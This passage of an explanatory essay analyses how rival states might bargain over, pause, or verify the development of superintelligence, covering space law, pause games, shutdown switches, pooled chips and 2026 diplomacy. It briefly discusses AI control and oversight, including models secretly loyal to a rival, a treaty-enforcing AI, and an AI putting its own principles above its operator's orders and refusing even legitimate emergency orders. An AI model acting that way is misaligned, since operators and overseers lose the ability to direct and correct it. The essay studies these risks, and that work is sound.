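That is plausible for most of what governments want, such as security and prosperity for their citizens. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount to a country, and the loser of a contest would keep a billionth of the prize. The table shows the smallest guaranteed share of the prize that would be worth as much to a country as the gamble of fighting for all of it, ignoring the costs of war.

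| Chance of winning everything | If twice the resources are worth twice as much | If each tenfold increase is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 35% |

In the last column, even two overconfident coalitions can reach a deal. If each believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each would settle for 1.6%, leaving nearly 97% to divide. In the middle column, both would demand 80%, and no division could satisfy them unless war would cause very large losses.

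The result therefore depends on what leaders care about. People who want to fill the universe with as many happy lives as possible may think that twice the resources are worth twice as much. Rivals who care mainly about being stronger than each other are even harder to satisfy, because each can improve its position only by worsening the other's.

A coalition might also never receive its promised share. With the values in the last column, two equal coalitions would prefer an even split to war if each thought the deal at least 52% likely to hold. With the values in the middle column, any risk of betrayal would make them prefer to gamble on war, if the costs of fighting are ignored. Coalitions that want only comfort and safety can therefore keep a deal despite considerable distrust, but ambitious ones need nearly perfect enforcement.

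### What space law settles

The main existing agreement on dividing space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. It forbids countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The treaty does not specify who owns extracted material. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have required an international system for sharing such resources, but none of the three leading space powers joined it. Forethought notes that it remains unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the 1967 treaty, and calls the American position very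 permissive.

This gap could matter far more for a Dyson swarm than for a few tonnes of lunar ice. If nobody may own Mercury but anyone may own what they remove from it, a coalition could arguably acquire the whole planet by taking it apart. The treaty doesn't divide up sunlight either. A country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches, so it could surround the Sun with collectors without formally claiming any territory.

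A country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. That delay is reasonable in diplomacy, but if a coalition's industry doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times larger by the end of the year.

Forethought would like countries to delay any large-scale use of space resources. They could ban certain uses, require approval from several countries, or begin with non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space. The rules could take effect only under certain conditions, for example once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Such conditional rules would require little of anyone today. But a space industry that doubled every month would grow from 1% to 100% in less than seven months, so countries would need to have inspectors and penalties ready beforehand.

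A small clause in a new space law might also help. It could make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for verified scientific purposes. Forethought thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance, because the people who negotiate space law regard rapid expansion as extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. Their disbelief makes serious talks hard to start, but it may also make governments more willing to make concessions, since they have less to lose by promising to share space when they don't know who will lead there or whether anyone will get there.

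### When a halt serves each side's interest

Rivals could also agree to wait. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used a simple game to work out when the usual objection to halting work on superintelligence is wrong. The objection is that each country would do better to keep going, whatever its rival does.

Two states each choose to race or to pause and prioritize safety. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control its AI. Both states then lose C, which can be larger than the value of winning.

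Racing while the other side pauses improves a state's chances. By how much depends on σ, a measure of how unpredictable the contest is. For two equal states with σ at 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the winner takes everything, pausing is then worth 0.5 and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

If the rival pauses, a state should pause too if C is more than about 1.6. But if the rival is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning, and the rival's AI may still ruin it, so it should pause only if C is more than about 8.9. Between these two values, each state wants to do whatever the other does, though both would rather pause together than race together.

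The table applies their formulas to two equal states.

| Situation | Lowest C at which a joint pause holds | Lowest C at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets half as much as the winner, σ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Winner takes everything, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The second row shows how a deal to divide the gains could support a deal to wait. If the loser can count on getting half as much as the winner, a joint pause holds even when the harm from losing control would be much smaller than the gain from winning. The third row shows that doubt about who will win also makes pausing easier.

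If one state would win 95% of the time when both make the same choice, it does best to pause whatever the other does, since it will probably win anyway. The weaker state keeps racing unless C is more than about 3.9, because taking risks is its only real chance of winning. An agreement would therefore have to offer more to the weaker state than to the leader, which the leader may resent.

In the formulas, when both states pause, each still has a chance of winning the full prize, with no risk of disaster. This is closer to a slow, safe race than to a halt in which nobody builds anything for decades. A real halt would postpone the prize and might leave some of the danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their game has only two players, who choose once and agree on how bad a disaster would be. They expect more players to make pausing harder, and think that a state in a longer game might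 pause only until extra safety was worth less to it than being first.

They argue that people's estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show what value of C a president would use. A leader can worry sincerely about AI and still think that defeat by a rival would be worse.

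In adversarial technological maturity, the AI does what its owners want, so the danger that makes pausing attractive in this game is absent. C could instead represent a war that ruins both sides, and the arithmetic would be the same if racing carried a 15% chance of such a war. But war might hurt one coalition much less than the other, and that coalition would have less reason to pause.

### Building the means to stop

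Countries that want to halt AI development also need the means to do it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that countries build an "off switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor dangerous AI work and restrict it when they decide to. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, expect the switch to be needed. They want it to lead to a worldwide halt in work on the most advanced AI until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades.

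Countries could build the switch before they agreed about the danger. A government that doubts AI will escape control might still want to be able to stop terrorists from using AI. Barnett and Scher rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. They rate an American project to dominate AI as high-risk for loss of control, war and a bad lock-in. These ratings are their own judgements, and they admit that a halt would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Their work includes a list of about 400 research questions, many of them about how the switch would function, so the switch is not ready to install.

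A halt before anyone has automated research would also delay the hostile contest, but the countries would still be rivals when it ended. If they kept building chips during the halt, whoever broke the agreement could advance faster than anyone can today. The delay would help only if countries used it to agree on how to divide the later gains.

### The long reflection

Ord's long reflection, which Karnofsky ranked as the best outcome, is a more ambitious use of the delay. Ideally, people would agree on the fairest compromise between their different hopes for the future, perhaps with the help of advanced technology. Karnofsky noted that choices such as which sorts of digital people to create first could be enormously important, and that hardly anyone was discussing them.

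Humanity as a whole would lose very little territory by waiting. The region that spacecraft could ever reach has a radius of about 16 billion light-years, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that radius by roughly one light-year a year. The region therefore loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, or 0.00002% in a thousand years. People alive now could lose much more, since some would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured.

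The period of reflection would also have to last. If it had a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. With a 0.1% chance, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Knowing this, each coalition would want to be in a strong position if the peace collapsed. People could reflect calmly for centuries only if some institution could stop anyone who tried to leave the agreement early.

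### Shared control of computing power

Several states could create such an institution by pooling most of their advanced chips. The institution would keep the chips at a few sites that every member could inspect, develop AI there, and give each member a quota of computing power based partly on population and need. The European Coal and Steel Community is a partial precedent. In the 1950s it put industries essential for war under a shared authority, only a few years after its members had fought each other.

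The organisation could punish minor violations by restricting access to its best AI, and serious ones by cutting off computing power. Members could also have their own switches, so that any 30% of them, for example, could shut down the chips even if the organisation's leaders objected. If those leaders tried to seize power and blocked the switches, states could still bomb the sites that hold the chips, which would be in remote places for this reason.

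The 30% threshold is a compromise between stopping too often and not stopping when necessary. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 5% chance of wrongly wanting a shutdown in any year. If any one of them could order it, the chance of a mistaken shutdown that year would be 40%. If three had to agree, it would be about 1%. If a real danger appeared and each member had an even chance of recognising it, the chance that at least three would do so is about 95%, while the chance that at least six would, enough for a majority, is about 38%. These figures assume that members judge independently. If they belonged to two blocs of five, either bloc could stop everything whenever it wanted a concession.

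Forethought also considers ways to avoid a race without dividing the chips. China might agree to let the United States develop superintelligence alone, in return for credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. Or many countries could develop it together. Joint development seems unlikely now, but Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s after centuries of wars, and Egypt and Israel became partners in the late 1970s only a few years after fighting each other. Both arrangements could leave a single project with overwhelming power, so Forethought prefers to spread control among several companies within the leading country, among democratic allies that balance one another, or across the whole world.

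### Unfair shares and the power of the enforcer

Coalitions that bargain under threat of war tend to divide resources according to strength. Such a deal may prevent a war and still give nothing to countries that couldn't have fought one. The division might last as long as the resources do. Poorer countries have already begun to complain about a milder version of this problem. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country would have a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

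The enforcer is a harder problem. It must be able to overcome any single member that cheats, but if it can overcome all of them together, no one can stop it from ruling. An agreement with many members can meet both conditions, because the other members can help the enforcer against a cheat and unite against the enforcer if it tries to seize power. Suppose five members each have 18% of the world's power and the enforcer has 10%. A member that cheats faces the other 82%, and an enforcer that tries to rule faces 90%. If there are instead only two coalitions with 45% each, whichever one captures the enforcer has a 55% majority. Karnofsky's contest might easily come down to two coalitions, which could then fight for control of a shared enforcer.

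Even a well-designed halt might lead to a bad lock-in. Barnett and Scher rate this risk as medium under the halt they prefer, the same as under today's light regulation.

One safeguard is to make agreements expire. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should need renewal, perhaps every 20 years, or after a certain amount of computation if AI is speeding up events. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. Because they were temporary, it was easier to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations over permanent agreements began five years later and took four years.

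But an expiry date also gives whichever side is stronger by then a chance to demand more. Suppose a coalition and its rival start out equal, and the rival doubles in size every year. If the coalition grows 5% more slowly, it will be half the rival's size after 20 years. The coalition would know this from the beginning, so it might refuse to sign a 20-year agreement or start preparing for the renegotiation straight away. Expiry is safer for rules about how to treat digital people than for the division of power, unless the agreement also keeps the parties growing at the same speed.

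### Checking that everyone complies

All these agreements require each side to check on the other. Factories, power stations and rockets are fairly easy to see, so countries could limit how many chips or power stations each may build in a year. Forethought thinks one side could start by making a pledge, and the other could check that it is kept and match it. Each side gains less from cheating when the other will notice and respond in kind.

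Software is much harder to monitor. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but better programs can do more with the same number. Suppose an agreement limits the computing power that anyone may use for an AI project, and software becomes three times as efficient every year. After a little over four years, a secret project with 1% of the permitted computing power could do what required the full amount at the start. The limit would have to keep falling to stay effective, and eventually it would affect ordinary businesses.

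States have hidden far more conspicuous programmes. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western governments learned its true size only when some of those employees defected. An automated programme would have fewer people who could defect.

AI could make inspection much more thorough. It could examine every satellite image and customs record, or search a rival's data centre and reveal only whether the rival had broken the rules. But thorough inspection produces false alarms. If inspectors check 1,000 sites a year and wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent ones, they will make about ten false accusations. If one site is cheating, fewer than one accusation in ten will be true. An agreement enforced by missile strikes would need a slower second check of each accusation, which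 would use up some of the time AI saved.

AI might also help to make promises binding. Forethought suggests that AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, so two coalitions could jointly build systems that carry out a treaty even if one of them becomes strong enough to break it. This would address the commitment problem, but it would also make mistakes permanent, which is one reason to want expiry dates.

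An AI that can police a treaty between great powers has to be very capable, so it might arrive at the same time as the AI that upsets the balance between them. Both sides would have to be confident that it wasn't misaligned or secretly loyal to the other, and then give it control of enough force to restrain the stronger side. If one coalition's power doubles every month and these preparations take a year, the leader will no longer need the treaty by the time it starts. Until the AI is in place, the agreement would have to rely on ordinary inspectors, satellites and chip registers.

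### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have begun to discuss the first small parts of such a system. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI.

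Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries keep to this, it could reduce the danger that machines turn a false alarm into a war. But it would be very hard for either country to check how the other's commanders make decisions.

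The same trip showed how far the two countries are from limiting the race. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and three days before the meeting Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

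Ten days earlier, on 9 November, a wider group had signed the Paris Call. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) commits signers to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the Call was too weak. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Without the United States and China, the two leading powers, it can't prevent the race that matters most, though its testing standards might be useful to them later.

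On 23 November, at the end of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Shared verification methods would be useful for almost any later agreement, whether to divide the gains or to wait. But the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so neither the Secretary-General nor the Council can impose a framework on them.

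None of these initiatives limits how fast anyone may grow or determines who will own the results. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, where they may settle some tariff cuts they left open in Shenzhen.

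## Ways to weaken the pressure without a full agreement

Rivals who can't agree to divide the gains or to wait can still reduce the temptation to rush or attack. Without a treaty, they can talk unofficially, develop AI more slowly, build better defences or share what they invent. A more contentious idea is to let one careful coalition get so far ahead that nobody can usefully compete with it.

### Unofficial talks

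In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky suggested building trust between the major powers through AI versions of Pugwash, a series of international conferences started in response to the danger of nuclear weapons. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* traces them to a 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet. They first met in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Participants spoke for themselves, mostly off the record, but many knew people in power at home.

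Talks between rivals can reduce fear by correcting false beliefs about what the other side is building or wants. They don't slow the other side's growth, so they can't solve a commitment problem between two sides that already understand each other.

Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) reports that many people credit the Pugwash conferences with laying the foundations for the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Historians have studied the last of these most closely. It strictly limited missile defences, which American scientists had come to think made war more likely. If each side has 1,000 missiles and a shield that can stop 100, the shield does little against a full attack. But a country that strikes first and destroys 900 of its enemy's missiles can then stop the 100 that remain, so the shield gives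 each side a reason to strike first.

Many Soviet scientists rejected this reasoning at first, and the Americans spent years arguing with them at Pugwash and in smaller meetings that grew out of it. The head of the Soviet delegation was sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Kubbig argues in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) that Pugwash and a smaller group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty contributed substantially to the Soviet Union's change of approach.

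It is much harder to show that the scientists changed Soviet policy. Few records survive of the advice that Soviet leaders received. The leaders also heard the argument from American officials, and they may already have decided that missile defences wouldn't work, in which case they gave up little by signing the treaty. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) says only that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly.

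Much of the praise for Pugwash also comes from insiders. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, point out that Joseph Rotblat, who helped found Pugwash, wrote many of the works about it. In 1972 the head of the Soviet group credited Pugwash proposals with six international agreements, but he was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting the group.

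Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, thought the case for Pugwash's influence was fairly strong. People closely involved in the negotiations had credited it, and Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. But Karnofsky was summarising a review of other people's work and hadn't examined a detailed case himself. The evidence fits the modest claim that Pugwash helped leaders towards treaties they already had other reasons to want. Even that would be good value, since the American branch thought it needed only $50,000 in 1963, about $500,000 today.

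AI scientists already hold similar meetings. Gardels compares Pugwash with a 2024 gathering in Venice that included Andrew Yao from China and Yoshua Bengio from Canada. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. US and Chinese officials are now exploring a channel for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the proposed channel would cover incidents that threaten national security, but that accusations of AI theft were souring relations. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency.

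Talks can backfire if one side treats them as a source of intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials defend the dialogue partly because it gives Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. If Beijing expects this, it may send people who reveal nothing. Governments also interfered with the Pugwash conferences. China controlled its delegation, and in the early 1960s the US State Department forbade some scientists who advised the government from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet colleagues. In a fast-moving contest, a coalition could pull ahead while using friendly talks to keep its rival patient.

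### Slower development

Karnofsky also suggested discouraging governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, and encouraging laboratories to think harder before publishing or scaling up their work. He hoped that slowing the race early would give people more time to avoid misaligned AI, build trust and understand their situation better, all of which would make a hostile contest less likely.

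The value of the time depends on what people can do with it. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of AI has half as long to help with safety research before a more capable one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, but they acknowledge the objection that researchers may need very capable systems to study, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too. They answer that addressing many of the dangers takes laws, diplomacy and changes in institutions, which better models can't speed up very much. They add that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails them.

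An obvious objection to slowing down alone is that it may give up the lead. A country that is two years ahead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but if it is only two months ahead, the same pause puts it four months behind. The pause could also cause the contest it was meant to prevent, because it gives others time to catch up, and several coalitions might then get the technology at nearly the same time.

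The history of nuclear testing suggests that when one side shows restraint, its rival sometimes follows. Nikita Khrushchev announced a Soviet halt to testing in 1958, and President Eisenhower joined him five months later. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, this helped lead to the 1963 test ban. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb in history. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, the United States didn't follow, and the Soviet Union started again in 1987. Both countries already had weapons that worked, so they gave up fairly little by pausing tests, whereas a country that paused AI development could give up far more.

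### Defences that don't threaten anyone

Better defences can reduce the fear of attack. Whether they keep up with attackers depends partly on how much both sides invest in total. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and attacks on software. In both cases, when attacker and defender each invest more, the increase helps the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high levels.

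For example, an attacker and a defender might separately search a program with 100 flaws, each with the same chance of finding any particular flaw. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Similarly, in a land war between two small armies, the defender leaves gaps along the border that the invader can slip through. A large enough defending army can cover the whole border.

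AI might make software much safer once it can search thoroughly for flaws, though the period before that could be worse than today. A coalition that falls behind also gets less protection. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker finds 99% of them while the defender finds only 90%, the attacker can use about ten. Slow repairs add to the problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, most of which rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals and power companies may have good reasons to be this cautious, but attackers don't have the same reasons to wait.

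A defence can also make its owner more dangerous, as the missile shield did. Even a vaccine could do this if one country kept it secret, because that country could release the disease without harming its own people. Giving the vaccine to everyone would remove the threat. Air filters against disease and repairs to widely used software are among the safest defences to spread, since a rival can use them too.

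Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike also reduce fear, because a government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, discusses a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that an enemy couldn't reliably destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could help locate submarines and missile launchers. Governments could respond by making weapons harder to find and giving themselves more time to decide whether to launch, although a rival might mistake a larger or better-hidden arsenal for preparations to attack.

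A coalition that backs up its digital people first has less to fear from retaliation, so two rivals would probably be safer if they finished their backups at about the same time. One might even have reason to help the other finish.

### Sharing technology or withholding it

Sharing technology narrows the gap between groups, which weakens the motive for a preventive attack. In the earlier example, the declining coalition attacks if its chance of winning will fall to 10%. Sharing enough technology to keep that chance at 30% would prevent the attack.

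Giving other groups knowledge can reassure them more than promising them money, because the leader can't take the knowledge back after becoming stronger. Renting AI to them over a network is safer for the leader, which can cut off a customer that misuses it, but the customer is much less reassured because it knows it can be cut off.

Sharing a technology is dangerous because it gives more people the means to do harm. If each group that holds it has a 1% chance each year of misusing it or letting it leak, the chance that this happens at least once within ten years is about 18% with two groups and 63% with ten. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

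Sharing methods for making AI safe looks less risky, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend cooperating on them. This would reduce the danger of misaligned AI. But a coalition also needs AI that reliably obeys its owners for a hostile contest, so sharing these methods could strengthen a rival. Sharing the gains rather than the technology, for example as cheap medicine or energy, would give others a reason to keep the peace without teaching them how to build weapons, though it would leave them dependent on the leader.

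Export controls are meant to preserve a lead by denying rivals the means to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, praised the American controls on AI chips in *Situational Awareness* (2024), but his own figures suggest that higher production costs alone wouldn't stop China. He estimated that making a chip, including its memory, costs less than 20% of Nvidia's price, and that chips account for 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, if Chinese chips cost three times as much to make, a data centre would cost at most about 24% more. Controls may have more effect by limiting how many advanced chips China can get, which Aschenbrenner regarded as a critical open question.

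In Sytsma's simulations, denying technology to a leader usually failed once an intelligence explosion had begun. Controls on a follower could start earlier, but they may make the follower hostile. In the summer of 1941, the United States responded to Japanese conquests by ending the exports that provided most of Japan's oil. This gave Japan's leaders a reason to fight before their reserves ran out, and they attacked Pearl Harbor that December. A country cut off from new chips can keep running its existing AI systems, but if it expects the controls to leave it permanently behind, it has a similar reason to act early.

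### The case for a commanding lead

Aschenbrenner argues more broadly that the free world must win the race to superintelligence. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's 20- to 30-year lead in military technology over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He argues that superintelligence could even allow the leading side to disarm a nuclear power. He also fears that a dictator who had it could rule permanently.

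He also wants the lead for safety. A two-year lead would give democracies room to slow down for six months at the most dangerous moment, while a two-month lead would not. He calls hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it in secret and gain an overwhelming advantage within months. He would instead offer China a deal once America is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation system, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb.

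If this worked, the hostile contest would never start. If the lead ran out too early, the contest could begin almost at once.

### Where the critics disagree

The critics of racing are a small group. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worked on the paper by Rendall and colleagues, and Dung contributed to the study of pausing by Roussel and colleagues. But like Katzke and Futerman, the two accept much of the racing view for the sake of argument and try to show that racing is still a mistake, so their case doesn't depend on dismissing superintelligence.

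Part of the disagreement is about how hard it is to align AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months of extra work at the right time might make a great difference. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing implies a high risk of losing control, though they don't estimate that risk. They reason that AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn to control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even perfect alignment would remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they consider, which also include preventive war and deliberate misuse.

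Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would rationally build superintelligence despite the risk. The government estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back, and it considers these outcomes equally bad. If better evidence raised the estimated chance of losing control to 30%, the government should stop. Research into how hard alignment is could therefore change the government's policy where appeals to caution would not.

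They also disagree about how long leads last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate a rival, and that spies could keep closing the gap by stealing the technology. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level stops the best-equipped states. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and wants to lock the laboratories down. Katzke and Futerman reply that preventing rivals from keeping up through theft would give them a stronger reason to attack. An intelligence explosion might extend the lead before anyone could react, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the result.

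The weakest part of Aschenbrenner's plan is that it relies on the leading country's restraint. China would have to believe a promise that nobody could enforce, made by a country that could disarm it. Aschenbrenner himself writes of a "terrible temptation" to use such power, and hopes the American constitution will contain it. Katzke and Futerman answer that the few people who control a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China.

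Both pairs of critics use payoff tables to argue that states could hold back if they trusted each other enough. The table here compares their numbers and shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before doing the same becomes the better choice.

| View | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing pays | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never enough |
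| Racing is dangerous | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Racing is very dangerous | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Racing is dangerous, but defeat is far worse | 5 | 3 | 1 | −10 | 85% |

"Racing pays" is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction of the view they oppose, and "racing is dangerous" is their own view. The 11% comes from Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The bottom row changes one value to represent a government that expects defeat to mean permanent tyranny. Such a government could accept everything the critics say about the dangers of racing and still need to be 85% sure that its rival would hold back. All these values are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into theirs beyond their order.

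The critics of racing take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they think such certainty is unrealistic. They also think a country can create the rival it fears by racing. In 2025 they saw little government money going into frontier AI and no good evidence that China was racing to AGI, so they doubted that a race had begun. Their advice becomes less useful if those conditions change. They make a good case against starting a race but offer much less guidance on what the leader should do once a race has started.

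### Checks inside the leading state

The leading country's institutions affect how much others have to fear from it. Karnofsky wrote that governments with more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders would help almost regardless of who was ahead. He added that he didn't feel great about any existing government's willingness to avoid entrenching one group's power.

Katzke and Futerman compare a safe superintelligence to a soldier who refuses illegal orders. It would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operator's instructions. Soldiers decide individually, but copies of one AI will probably all refuse or all obey, so a single flaw in training or a secret change could remove this safeguard from every copy at once. A government could reduce this risk by using systems from several developers and letting courts and legislators inspect their instructions. An AI that can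 refuse illegal orders could also refuse a legitimate one in an emergency, and whoever wrote its principles would gain a great deal of power.

Companies can also check each other. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A competitor has a strong motive to look for faults and may find ones that a company's own staff overlook or excuse. But tests of public models wouldn't cover any more powerful systems that a company keeps for itself.

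This kind of openness conflicts with the secrecy that a commanding lead requires. A government could ease the conflict by publishing who may command its AI and which orders the AI must refuse, without revealing how to build it. Foreign governments would still need a way to confirm that the copies in use followed these rules.
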